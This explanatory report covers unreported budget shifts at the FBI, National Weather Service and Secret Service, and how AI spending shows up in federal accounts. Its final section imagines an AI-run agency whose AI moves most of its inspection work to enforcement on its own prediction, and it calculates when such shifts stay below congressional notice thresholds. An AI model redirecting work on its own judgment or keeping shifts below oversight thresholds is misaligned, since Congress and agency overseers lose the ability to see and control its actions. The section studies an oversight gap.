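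The FBI had a strong case for moving quickly. Mueller could not have known in June 2002 how many leads would come in, and a field office could hardly wait 15 days for the committees before following one. His general warning may have been the most he could honestly offer at the time. But the FBI had time records throughout the year and could have used them to report the shift as it grew. The inspector general recommended that the bureau regularly compare its plans with its time records.

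### What the shift cost

The effects on criminal investigations were uneven. The number of FBI field agents working on financial institution fraud cases involving less than $100,000 fell from 111 in fiscal 2000 to 20 in fiscal 2004. The inspector general concluded that no other agency had filled most of the gap, and local police said many of these crimes were going unaddressed. One field office cut its drug squads from at least nine to three. The FBI as a whole referred 48 percent fewer drug matters to federal prosecutors. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau referred more, but not enough to make up the difference.

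The inspector general sent a survey to about 3,500 state and local law enforcement agencies, and most of those that responded saw no effect on their own investigations of traditional crime. Between 5 and 9 percent reported a negative effect, depending on the type of crime. In interviews, officials described more problems, including heavier caseloads and complex financial crimes that their departments could not handle alone.

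Case counts would have given outsiders some warning, but they can be a poor guide to effort. The FBI opened 45 percent fewer criminal cases in fiscal 2004 than in fiscal 2000, a steeper drop than the one in agents' time. Between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2003, it cut the number of agents working on bank robberies by 26 percent but opened 485 more bank robbery cases. Outsiders can't tell from the counts alone whether the agents became more efficient or did less on each case.

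### How the FBI recorded its effort

The FBI could produce these comparisons because its timekeeping was much more detailed than its budget categories. Field agents reported each day the share of their time they had spent on each type of case. The system had more than 750 classifications, such as bank robbery and health care fraud, grouped into 12 programs. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General analyzed about a million records covering four years.

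Changes in the categories could still mislead a reader. The FBI's allocation for violent crime and major offenders fell from 2,004 agents in fiscal 2000 to 1,009 in fiscal 2003, mostly because the bureau moved gang and theft investigations into a new program. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calculated that, with the agents on those investigations included, violent crime's share of the field force had fallen by about two percentage points instead of ten.

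The plan also assigned only about a third of the FBI's 27,484 positions in fiscal 2003 to particular kinds of investigation. It listed field office supervisors as a single group called "management", support staff by the type of help they provided, and headquarters employees by division. An auditor could see from the plan how many investigative support staff a field office had, but not whether they were working on terrorism.

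The time records were only as accurate as the agents' daily entries, and even an accurate entry might not show a change in purpose. The FBI classified each case by the crime under investigation, but it also told field offices to give priority to criminal cases with ties to terrorism. An agent who investigated a fraud because it might be funding an attack could therefore record the day under fraud, and the inspector general's figures would count it as traditional crime.

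## What happened when agencies moved money and did not tell Congress?

In fiscal 2010 and 2011, the National Weather Service moved millions of dollars between programs without giving Congress the notice its appropriations act required. Its finance office did this mainly by changing the accounting codes on bills it had already paid, and continued for more than a year after the first complaints. In fiscal 2009, the Secret Service overspent its budget for protecting presidential candidates by $5.1 million and notified Congress five months late. Both agencies broke the Antideficiency Act, although the Secret Service covered the overspending from its own appropriation.

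### A gap in the Weather Service's budget

The Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had a budget of about $1 billion a year. More than 60 percent of it was in a single program, project or activity (PPA) called Local Warnings and Forecasts, which mostly paid for staff. The rest went to narrower programs, such as weather radars, the weather radio network and the Advanced Weather Interactive Processing System (AWIPS), the computer system forecasters use to combine weather data.

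These programs shared $40 million to $42 million a year in costs such as rent, utilities and headquarters staff. According to an internal inquiry by NOAA (2012), the finance office charged most programs a percentage of their funding, 5.7 percent in fiscal 2010 and 4.81 percent in fiscal 2011. It charged Local Warnings and Forecasts a set amount. It exempted two programs, for supercomputing and forecast guidance, because it believed charging them would "cripple mission performance." The charges raised $30 million to $32 million a year, about $10 million less than the shared costs.

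The finance office knew about the gap from the start. One official told the inquiry that a rate above 5 percent would "attract questions about the cost of overhead", and that programs often had money left at the end of the year to cover the difference.

Pay was also rising faster than the budget. In fiscal 2009, Congress stopped the Weather Service from leaving forecaster jobs vacant to save money, and did not let it close field offices or shorten their hours. By fiscal 2011, the agency was covering $11.3 million in labor costs without extra funding. Managers' estimates of the total shortfall ranged from $35 million to $99 million, partly because they disagreed about which work was essential.

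Others doubted that Congress was to blame. Kathryn Sullivan, NOAA's deputy administrator and a leader of the inquiry, told a House subcommittee that the Weather Service's leaders had told their superiors its funding was sufficient (Sullivan, *Mismanagement of Funds at the National Weather Service*, 2012). The subcommittee's staff noted that Congress had given the Weather Service more than the administration requested in all but two years since fiscal 2007 (AIP, *Subcommittee Questions National Weather Service on Management of Funding*, 2012).

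### How the finance office moved the money

The Commerce Department's accounting system had a tool for correcting mistakes in how staff had coded past expenses. Its official name was a "summary level transfer", although it moved expenses between accounting codes and left the money where it was. The finance office used it to make one program pay another's bills:

1. It looked for programs that could manage without some of their money until the next fiscal year. In fiscal 2011, for example, it cut three months from the AWIPS maintenance contract, which released about $3.8 million.
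2. It put the released money under the control of the Weather Service's headquarters. On paper, the money still belonged to AWIPS.
3. It took expenses that Local Warnings and Forecasts had already paid and recoded them as AWIPS expenses.
4. Local Warnings and Forecasts then had the same amount to spend again, and the finance office could use it to cover shortfalls elsewhere.

On September 13, 2010, for instance, the office recoded $2.3 million in past expenses from Local Warnings and Forecasts (LWF). It charged $1.5 million of them to AWIPS, most of the rest to a program for river and flood forecasting, and about $300,000 to two research programs run by a different part of NOAA. It wrote in the system that it did this "to move expenses out of LWF in order to free up availability" for year-end costs.

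The Department of Commerce later reported the largest moves to GAO, the President and Congress. It could give only upper limits:

| Fiscal year | Program that lost money | Amount (up to) | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | AWIPS | $9.3 million | Local Warnings and Forecasts |
| 2011 | AWIPS | $5.5 million | Local Warnings and Forecasts |
| 2011 | Weather radio | $4.6 million | Local Warnings and Forecasts, which freed money for radars |

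The weather radio money came from a separate account for buying and building equipment, so using it for everyday operations was a transfer. The department had limited authority to make transfers, but it had to give the same notice as for a reprogramming. At the time, the rule required 15 days' notice for moves above $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less. All three amounts in the table were at least nine times the $500,000 threshold.

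The finance office knew about the limit. In late 2009, a routine program review found that the office had taken about $611,000 from AWIPS to cover a shortfall in weather radio. When staff learned that moving more than $500,000 might require notice to Congress, the office returned $112,000 to AWIPS, which brought the total just below the limit. The next year, it began sending AWIPS money through headquarters, where the payments could look like AWIPS's share of common costs.

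One official defended the moves by arguing that AWIPS had not been paying its fair share and that some of its money had covered common costs. The argument has some merit, because the agency did have to pay the rent out of some budget. But the office had created the gap itself by charging too little and exempting some programs, and it also spent AWIPS money on weather balloons and employees' moving expenses.

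### Why the controls did not catch it

The department had several financial controls, but Sullivan testified that they were not designed to detect this kind of activity. Each one checked something else:

| Control | What it checked | Why it missed the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting system | Whether a program had enough money for a new purchase | The recoded expenses were old ones, and the programs receiving them had money |
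| Weather Service finance office | Whether a recoding was proper | The office was directing the recodings |
| NOAA finance office | Whether a recoding followed certain technical rules | The rules did not cover moves between PPAs |
| NOAA's budget reviews | Whether spending matched the Weather Service's own plans | The moves did not show up as departures from those plans |
| Commerce Department | Formal reprogramming requests | The Weather Service did not submit requests for these moves |

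One of NOAA's technical rules required staff to keep an expense's object class when they recoded it. A salary charged to AWIPS instead of Local Warnings and Forecasts was still recorded as a salary, so the object-class table for the operations account would have looked the same.

A reader who compared AWIPS's funding with its reported spending might not have noticed anything either. The recoded expenses replaced the spending that the program had given up, so AWIPS would have appeared to use its money roughly as planned. The moves were also hard to see in Local Warnings and Forecasts, a much larger PPA. In fiscal 2010, recoding added a net $7.4 million in expenses to AWIPS's operating budget, or 19 percent of its funding. It removed a net $8.3 million from Local Warnings and Forecasts, but that was only 1.3 percent of the PPA.

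NOAA had made the Local Warnings and Forecasts PPA broad so that the Weather Service could respond quickly to storms and new technology. Because the agency had so much freedom within that PPA, senior officials assumed that questionable movements of money elsewhere were allowed too.

### Why nobody could work out the total

The Weather Service recoded expenses about 4,700 times in fiscal 2010 and 2011. The finance office moved each batch of expenses as a single dollar amount, without listing the bills in it. NOAA's policy required supporting documents, but the office had not kept them. Several employees said the office preferred to give instructions in person rather than by email. Some recodings may have been legitimate corrections, but the inquiry could not identify them all without a full audit.

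AIP, a physics organization that reports on science policy, put the total moved at $43.8 million. NOAA's administrator, Jane Lubchenco, told a House hearing that the moves amounted to 4 percent of the Weather Service's budget and called them "very clever" and "hidden", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Lubchenco*. Both figures suggest that more money was moved than the $19.4 million in the table of the largest moves, but neither can replace the missing records.

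NOAA hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton in August 2012 to try to establish the full amount. In its later report on the violations, the Department of Commerce said it still could not determine the exact extent.

### Eighteen months of complaints

People inside and outside the finance office understood what was happening. At least three employees refused to recode expenses, and one told the office, "not going to launder money for you." Others complained anonymously. The dates below come from NOAA's inquiry and from the department's inspector general, Zinser (2012), in *Mismanagement of Funds at the National Weather Service*:

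| Date | Complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | A letter to a senior NOAA official alleged "financial deceit" | NOAA gave it to the finance office it accused, which drafted a reply but apparently never sent it |
| June 2010 | GAO forwarded a nearly identical letter to the inspector general | The inspector general's office filed it without action |
| October 2010 | A card left for a Commerce official asked about a "missing $8 to $10 million" | Neither NOAA nor the inspector general had a record of receiving it |
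| October 2010 | An online complaint told the inspector general about the AWIPS money | The inspector general's staff began a review in December |
| June 2011 | Another complaint said that finance staff were "building a cover story" | The inspector general sent it to NOAA in July, and NOAA ordered an inquiry in August |

The senior official who received the first letter had not taken it seriously, assuming that the writer did not understand how flexible the budget was. In March 2011, during the inspector general's review, AWIPS managers told his staff that they had lost more than $10 million in fiscal 2010 and did not know where it had gone. In April, budget officials explained that most of it had paid for overhead but insisted that this was not a reprogramming. The inspector general did not send a formal memo about the problem until November.

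The moves continued after NOAA ordered its inquiry. A month later, on September 20, 2011, the finance office recoded more than $2.5 million in expenses to the weather radio program. A NOAA official had discussed the AWIPS money with the finance office that summer and asked for better documentation, but had not told the office to stop.

NOAA's first investigators reported on November 28, 2011, that the finance office had broken the law. NOAA placed the Weather Service's chief financial officer on leave, told the appropriations committees that it planned a larger investigation, and finished that investigation in May 2012. A separate investigation by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2013) concluded that senior leaders had allowed unauthorized reprogramming to continue "over multiple fiscal years" by ignoring their program managers' repeated warnings.

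### Consequences for programs and officials

The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had profited. The person who directed the moves seemed to be trying to keep underfunded programs running, and Sullivan said investigators found no evidence that the moves had endangered lives or delayed forecasts. But the moves delayed the replacement of AWIPS servers by a year, which increased the risk of failures, and some managers doubted that the Weather Service would ever finish improving its radio network. Managers had to keep rewriting their plans because they did not know how much money they would lose.

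The Weather Service could have asked Congress for permission. One employee argued that without the fiscal 2011 moves, the agency would have overspent and broken the Antideficiency Act anyway. But when NOAA asked the appropriations committees to approve a $36 million reprogramming in 2012, they approved it in about a month. The money came mainly from research, spare parts and planned improvements, and it let the Weather Service avoid furloughing 5,000 employees. A similar request in 2010 might have brought awkward questions about overhead, but the agency would probably have received at least part of what it needed.

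The Department of Commerce held four officials responsible. The head of the Weather Service and its chief financial officer, whom the department considered primarily responsible, retired after the investigation began. Two of their subordinates received unpaid suspensions, one for five days and the other for two. The inspector general found enough evidence to suspect that the violations were knowing and willful, which would make them crimes punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. Commerce therefore sent the case to the Justice Department.

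It also gave NOAA's chief financial officer a role in supervising the finance chiefs of the Weather Service and other NOAA offices, and ordered a review of how the whole department recoded expenses.

### The Secret Service's campaign costs

The Secret Service also overspent, but made no comparable effort to hide it. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2009 set aside $41.1 million of the agency's $1.4 billion appropriation to protect presidential candidates. The 2008 campaign was unusually demanding, with more than 700 candidate trips in its final weeks, and about 2 million people attended the inauguration. The agency realized in the fall of 2008 that it might run short.

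GAO's *Secret Service* (2010) describes how the Secret Service divided the cost of the inauguration among three PPAs. It charged $4.1 million to candidate protection because the President-elect was there, $1 million to general protection because President Bush and former presidents were there, and $5.6 million to special security events because the inauguration was officially one. The agency had no written procedure for dividing such costs, and its budget staff were unsure whether they were dividing them correctly.

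The Secret Service told its parent department, Homeland Security, about the shortfall on January 15, 2009. Candidate protection ended with the inauguration five days later, so the agency had incurred all of its costs by then. The department looked for money to help but did not tell the agency to prepare a reprogramming request until May. On June 30, the department notified the committees that it was moving $5.1 million into candidate protection.

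The law required the Secret Service to give Congress 15 days' notice before reprogramming more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less. GAO's *U.S. Secret Service* (2010) measured the agency's $5.1 million reprogramming against the $5 million threshold. The reprogramming also exceeded the 10 percent threshold, which was $4.1 million for the candidate-protection program, project or activity. The agency's former chief financial officer told GAO that he had not thought notice was necessary.

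The appropriations committees might have spotted the problem earlier, because a monthly spending report from the Secret Service showed a negative balance of $4.1 million for candidate protection. But earlier reports had also included negative balances, so another one may not have looked unusual. The reports were also not very reliable, because the accounting system did not organize costs by program, project or activity (PPA) and staff had to compile the figures by hand. One report overstated spending on one PPA by $3 million and understated another by the same amount.

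Agencies struggle to give advance notice when they have two or three days to prepare for a candidate's trip, but much of the delay in 2009 came after the campaign. On February 25, 2010, the Secret Service asked Homeland Security for extra money for a nuclear summit in April. The department rejected the request, partly because the request did not explain the effects of using the Secret Service's own money. OMB approved a revised version in three days, but the committees did not receive it until three days before the summit. They had questions, so the department revised the request again and sent it to them on April 16, after the summit was over.

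### Why money moved without notice is unavailable

The Antideficiency Act bars an agency from obligating more money than is legally available to it. In both cases, Congress had written that "none of the funds" would be available for a reprogramming above the threshold unless the agency first notified the committees. The Secret Service therefore could not use such a reprogramming to pay for candidate protection until it gave notice, even if another PPA had money to spare.

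GAO had already applied this reasoning to a different kind of notice. After the September 11 attacks, Congress provided money for loan guarantees to airlines, but the money could be used only after the President notified Congress that it was needed. The board in charge signed a guarantee committing $172 million in January 2002, and the President did not send the notice until May. GAO decided that the board and OMB had broken the Antideficiency Act, and cited that decision when it reached the same conclusion about the Secret Service.

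The violation depended on the wording of the appropriations act, which applied the notice rule to amounts specified in the explanatory statement. That statement listed a separate amount for candidate protection. GAO's *2011 Appropriations Law Forum* (2011) explains that the act's wording made this amount, $41.1 million, the legally binding baseline for measuring a reprogramming. The Secret Service could have moved more money into candidate protection if it had given notice in time.

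The link to the Antideficiency Act makes a missed notice much more serious for an agency. The agency has to report the violation to the President and Congress, with a copy to GAO, and the officials responsible can be disciplined or even prosecuted. Telling the committees afterward does not undo the violation, because the agency has already committed money that was not available at the time.

### How the violations came to light

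These cases, along with OPM's 2020 reorganization, came to light in different ways:

| Case | What exposed it | When the appropriations committees learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, late 2009 | A routine program review inside NOAA | The finance office reduced the move and gave no notice |
| Weather Service, fiscal 2010 and 2011 | Anonymous complaints | After NOAA's first investigation, in November 2011 |
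| Secret Service, fiscal 2009 | A shortfall that the agency needed help to cover | June 2009, more than five months after the spending |
| OPM, 2020 | A reorganization that a House subcommittee chairman asked GAO about | By October 2020, about two months after the reorganization |

OPM's failure to consult the committees is the most recent violation in the table, and in that case people could see that an office had closed. The Weather Service's moves barely changed its offices or object classes, so Congress had to rely on employees who knew about the moves.

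Those employees had reasons to complain. AWIPS and weather radio managers had lost money they were counting on, and finance staff had asked some of them to take part. If no manager misses the money an agency moves, or few people know about the move, there may be no complaint to investigate. The Secret Service might also have drawn less attention if it had found enough money in its own budget instead of asking Homeland Security for help.

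The known cases are those that somebody caught, so they cannot show how often agencies move money without the required notice. Even the account of the Weather Service case may be incomplete. A complaint in June 2012 alleged that the practice dated back to 2004, but NOAA's inquiry focused on fiscal 2010 and 2011 and examined only a sample of the recodings from those two years.

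## How would AI-run work appear in an agency's accounts?

If AI took over an agency's work, the agency's accounts would show lower payroll, fewer full-time equivalents (FTEs) and a new or larger charge for contract services. That charge could be much smaller than the payroll it replaced, and it usually wouldn't show what work the AI did. Judging by the AI uses that agencies report, no agency is close to being AI-run at the end of 2026, but they already buy enough AI to show how it appears in the accounts.

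### How much agencies rely on AI

OMB collects a list of AI uses from agencies each year. The 2025 list had 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half of the 2025 uses, 1,818, had reached the pilot stage or regular use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

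Some of the growth may come from better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the growth was probably due to both new uses and improved reporting, and also to NASA. NASA alone listed 425 uses, roughly 2,260 percent more than the year before.

The list counts uses rather than hours of work, so a chatbot for a whole department and a tool for a single laboratory could each count once. Readers cannot tell from it what share of an agency's work AI does.

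Many of the systems help staff with their work. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its workforce Claude, Anthropic's AI model. HHS needs it for chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026). The Defense Department's Maven system picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess.

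Some AI systems carry out a task alone. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in the summer of 2025, including voice bots that answer routine questions from taxpayers, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). These bots save employees time on the phone. The IRS also uses AI to rank tax returns for audit, but a voice bot cannot choose to switch to that work, whereas the AI in an AI-run agency could.

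Agencies can now buy products that come a little closer to AI-run work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, offers a "digital workforce" from the company CORAS that does analysis, reporting and paperwork. According to a description GSA quotes, it works under rules that people write, "with a person approving every result".

The 2025 list is already somewhat out of date. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude at federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. That growth may have started from a low level, and the company did not say how much of the agencies' work involved Claude.

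### When AI replaces staff

Suppose that the hypothetical agency that replaced 60 of its employees with a $9.6 million contractor had bought an AI service for $1.6 million instead:

| | Before | Contractor replaces 60 employees | AI replaces 60 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits (millions) | $80.0 | $70.4 | $70.4 |
| Contract services (millions) | $8.0 | $17.6 | $9.6 |
| All other classes (millions) | $12.0 | $12.0 | $12.0 |
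| Money freed (millions) | $0 | $0 | $8.0 |
| FTEs | 500 | 440 | 440 |

Payroll and staffing fall by the same amount in both cases. The main difference is the $8.0 million the AI frees, which the agency can spend on something else or leave unspent. The new spending may be much easier to notice than the AI bill.

If the agency had dropped the 60 employees' work altogether, its accounts would look almost the same, apart from the $1.6 million. A reader would need a measure of output, such as the number of permits issued, to tell whether the work was still being done.

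If AI helps employees finish their usual work faster and they spend the extra time on other tasks, payroll would stay the same and the only change in the accounts would be the AI bill. When an agency replaces a contractor with AI, the money may stay in the same object class. If a contractor on a fixed-price contract starts using AI to do the work, the agency's accounts may not change.

### Where agencies record the cost

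None of the object classes is specifically for AI. The class depends on how the agency gets it, and the choices below are the most likely ones:

| How the agency gets AI | Likely object class | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Service from a company | 25.7, operation of equipment, or 25.2, other services | A contract service |
| Service from another agency | 25.3, goods and services from federal sources | A payment within the government |
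| Its own servers | 31.0, equipment | A purchase of equipment |
| Consultants who use AI | 25.1, advisory services | A purchase of advice |
| A new feature in existing software | The class for that software | No separate AI cost |

The first route is probably the most common for planned purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so they may not be typical. However, agency officials also told GAO that they often buy AI as a service.

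An agency can also acquire AI without deciding to buy it. GSA bought software to track building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GSA's accounts would show a payment for maintenance software.

The class can differ even when two agencies use the same model for the same work. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to models from several companies. It was free when GSA launched it in August 2025, but agencies now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). An agency that used Claude through USAi would probably use class 25.3, because it would be paying GSA. An agency that bought Claude from a reseller would use one of the contract classes.

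GSA promotes USAi as a way to save agencies months of work on purchasing and testing (Bracken 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). If that persuades more agencies to use the platform, more federal AI spending will appear as payments between agencies.

### Three ways to pay for AI

An agency can pay for AI by the user, by the amount it uses, or by reserving computing capacity in advance. The bill responds differently in each case:

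| Payment method | What sets the price | If the AI does more work | If the AI switches tasks but uses the same amount of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user license | Number of users | No change | No change |
| Metered use | Amount of text or other data processed | The bill rises | No change |
| Capacity bought in advance | Amount reserved, and for how long | No change until the agency needs more capacity | No change |

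A change in an AI system's tasks is likely to show up in the accounts only if the agency pays for metered use and the new tasks need more or less computing. Companies usually meter use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose an AI system reviews 100,000 permit applications a month, using 20,000 tokens on each, at a price of $5 per million tokens. The monthly bill is $10,000. If the system stops reviewing 50,000 of those applications and instead reads 25,000 complaint files, using 40,000 tokens on each, the bill is still $10,000.

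A change in the bill is also weak evidence of a change in work. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of models often cost much more than old ones, so a bill can rise because an agency upgraded. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that the research firm Gartner has said vendors are not open enough about how they count and charge for tokens. An analyst at another firm, Forrester, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for a large share of the cost.

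Budget records don't show some changes in an agency's use of AI because they record obligations, the amounts the agency has committed to spend. An agency may commit an estimated amount for the year when it places an order, then draw on it as the bills arrive. Its use of AI could double in March and halve in June without changing the obligation, as long as the bills stayed within that amount.

Per-user licenses are an especially poor fit for AI that works alone, because the number of users may have little to do with how much the AI does. Sellers can charge by another unit instead, such as the machine. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. A license like that would show how many vehicles had the software, but not what the software did.

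GSA chose metered pricing for USAi because it did not expect most employees to use the platform much. Metering is a sensible way to save money, and it gives agencies a better record of use than licenses would. On its website, GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. Those reports could help show where use is growing, but the accounts that go to Congress contain only the cost.

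### ChatGPT for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that it would offer federal agencies OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA 2025), and it soon announced a similar $1 offer for Claude (GSA 2025). According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user a year on GSA's contract schedule, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users.

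By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under GSA's program, making it available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $1 each, 120 orders would cost $120. Some orders may have been for more expensive products, but the largest deals added little to federal accounts. The Budget Appendix reports spending in millions of dollars, so a $1 purchase would not appear there.

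The purchases mattered much more than their price suggests. GSA estimates that its AI agreements saved the government about $1.4 billion, probably measured against regular prices. But not everyone with access used the products. OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local governments.

The cheapest offers are now ending. The table gives the prices on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November 2026 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI):

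| Product | Price in August 2025 | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% discount on tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% discount on tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini, from Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

Two smaller products, Perplexity and Grok, still cost less than 50 cents per agency and will until March 2027. The new agreements for ChatGPT and Claude have no minimum purchase, so agencies pay only for what they use.

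The change will make AI spending easier to see in the accounts for fiscal 2027, but it will also distort comparisons with earlier years. GSA planned for the ChatGPT agreement to take effect on October 1, 2026, the first day of that fiscal year. An agency's spending on ChatGPT could therefore rise from $1 in one year to several million dollars in the next, even if its staff use it no more than before. A reader could easily conclude that the agency had just started using AI, when it had started a year earlier.

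HHS may have come to depend on Claude during a year when its accounts would have shown almost no cost for it. In October 2026, as the $1 offer for Claude was about to end, the department announced that it intended to buy more service from Anthropic without competition, to keep its existing deployment running. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission that HHS depended on Claude.

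### Dividing a shared AI bill

When several programs use the same AI service, the agency has to decide how much each should pay. Many departments pay for shared services through a working capital fund, which buys a service centrally and charges the offices that use it. Those offices pay from their own appropriations and may record the payments as purchases from another part of the government.

The fund can charge each program for its measured use or by a fixed formula, such as a share based on staff numbers. The Weather Service's percentage charge for rent and headquarters costs was one such formula. A formula costs little to run, and programs know at the start of the year what they will owe. Metered charges are harder to plan for and might deter a program from using a helpful tool.

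But a formula separates a program's charge from the work the AI does for it. Suppose that an agency has a $10 million AI bill and three programs. The permits program used to have 200 employees, and AI has replaced 100 of them:

| Program | Employees | Share of AI use | Charge based on staff (millions) | Charge based on use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 100 | 60% | $2.5 | $6.0 |
| Inspections | 200 | 20% | $5.0 | $2.0 |
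| Complaints | 100 | 20% | $2.5 | $2.0 |
| Total | 400 | 100% | $10.0 | $10.0 |

Under the staff formula, the permits program pays a quarter of the bill although it accounts for 60 percent of the use. Its charge fell from $4.0 million to $2.5 million when AI replaced half of its staff, because its share of the agency's employees shrank. A reader who used the charges to measure AI's work would conclude that the program relied on AI less than before.

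Charging for use would avoid this, but the agency would have to know which program each request was for. That is simple if each program has its own vendor account, but harder if one AI system serves all three or if a single task, such as checking a company's safety record, helps with both permits and inspections. The agency would then need a rule for dividing the cost, much as the Secret Service had to divide the cost of the 2009 inauguration.

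### How well agencies can identify their AI spending

The Defense Department has had trouble just listing its AI projects. In April 2021 it gave Congress an inventory that left out classified projects and any funded from operation and maintenance accounts. The department could not yet examine those accounts in enough detail, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Officials expected to find more projects there but couldn't estimate how many.

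This was a large omission, given how much daily work those accounts pay for. Research projects are easier to find in the budget, so the inventory was more likely to include an AI system the department was developing than one it had bought and put to use in an office.

GAO found similar gaps elsewhere in the department's records. It reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the department's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources needed, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify which of its staff worked on AI. The department may have improved its records since then.

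In GAO's 2026 report, officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA said that AI costs were hard to understand, partly because they were unsure how vendors set their prices. Staff on an Army AI project added that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing and cloud services needed to keep it running. If an agency puts those services under its general technology budget, a line labeled "AI" will understate what it spends on AI.

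Congress provides some money specifically for AI. GAO put the recent government-wide total at about $1.7 billion, and the Army has a protected $10 million for "AI integration". Agencies can also buy AI with their general appropriations, so these figures don't cover all federal AI spending.

An agency could pay for AI from a general appropriation without listing it separately. The Labor Department's 2026 operating plan, for example, has six lines for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, none of them for AI. If the bureau used AI to collect prices, it could include the cost in Prices and Cost of Living, along with the pay of the economists who checked the results. That would be proper budgeting, since the line describes the purpose of the work, not how it is done.

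### When AI drafts the justification

Agencies can now use AI to write about their work as well as to do it. HHS listed drafting and summarizing among the uses for Claude. Its notice did not mention budget documents, though the department's budget staff write a long justification every year. FEMA had already used generative AI to help write parts of local communities' plans for reducing damage from natural disasters, but it had retired the system by February 2026.

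AI might improve some justifications. It could write a page on each program, even those with level funding, by searching workload records that budget staff have no time to read. It could also compare a draft with earlier years' justifications and point out a target that the agency had dropped without saying so.

The narrative in a budget justification would become weaker evidence of what the agency does. A detailed account of a program used to suggest that somebody who knew the program had spent time on it. AI can write an equally detailed account from last year's justification and a few new numbers. That account may describe work the agency no longer does, and a reader could not tell this from the writing.

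Agency officials remain responsible for the text, and OMB still has to clear it. But reviewers can catch a mistake only if they know the program or check the draft against other records. In an AI-run agency, fewer people would have done the work themselves, and the AI system that divided up the work might also draft the description of it. An error in the system's records could then appear in both the narrative and the workload figures, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is correct.

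## Could an AI-run agency shift its effort without crossing a notification threshold?

Yes, and in many accounts it could do so legally. The notice rules apply to shifts of money, and an AI system can change what it works on without changing what any program pays. Whether a shift in effort crosses a threshold depends mostly on how the agency divides its AI bill, how large that bill is, and whether the baseline lists programs, offices or something else.

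### A worked example

The agency in this example and its figures are invented. Congress gives it a lump sum of $400 million, which the committees' table divides into $160 million for inspections, $140 million for licensing and $100 million for enforcement. Those totals include a $40 million AI bill, which the three programs split according to use. Inspections pay $20 million for 50 percent of the use, licensing pays $12 million for 30 percent, and enforcement pays $8 million for 20 percent.

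At the start of the fiscal year, the AI moves 60 percent of its inspection work to enforcement, perhaps because it predicts that legal cases will bring in more fines. Inspections fall from 50 to 20 percent of the AI's work, and enforcement rises from 20 to 50 percent. The agency doesn't hire or lay off anyone, and it signs no new contract.

| Program | Planned total (millions) | AI charge in that total (millions) | Total after the shift if charges follow use (millions) | Total after the shift under a fixed formula (millions) |
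|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $160 | $20 | $148 | $160 |
| Licensing | $140 | $12 | $140 | $140 |
| Enforcement | $100 | $8 | $112 | $100 |
| Total | $400 | $40 | $400 | $400 |

If each program pays for its metered use, $12 million moves from inspections to enforcement. OPM's limit in fiscal 2020 was "$5,000,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less", according to GAO's *Office of Personnel Management* (2022). For programs of this size, the lower figure is $5 million. Both the cut to inspections and the increase to enforcement would exceed that limit.

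Now suppose the agency fixed the shares at 50, 30 and 20 percent before the year began. Every program still pays what it planned, and no money moves between lines in the baseline. Under GAO's test the agency has not reprogrammed, so the limit does not apply, whatever its size. The AI could stop its inspection work and the totals would still match the committees' table.

### When the AI costs less

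A lower price for AI has a similar effect. Suppose the same work costs $4 million a year instead of $40 million, and the programs spend the difference on other things, so their totals stay the same. Even with metered charges, redirecting as much work as before now moves only $1.2 million. That is far below a $5 million limit, though above the $1 million limit that the U.S. Code sets for the State Department.

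The amount that moves is the AI bill multiplied by the share used for inspections (0.5) and the part of that work that shifts (0.6), or 30 percent of the bill. An agency can therefore work out how large its bill must be before the same shift requires notice:

| Limit on an increase | Where it applies | AI bill above which the shift crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Commerce-Justice-Science act | About $1.7 million |
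| $1 million | State Department | About $3.3 million |
| $5 million | Homeland Security act | About $16.7 million |
| $15 million | Defense Department operations | $50 million |

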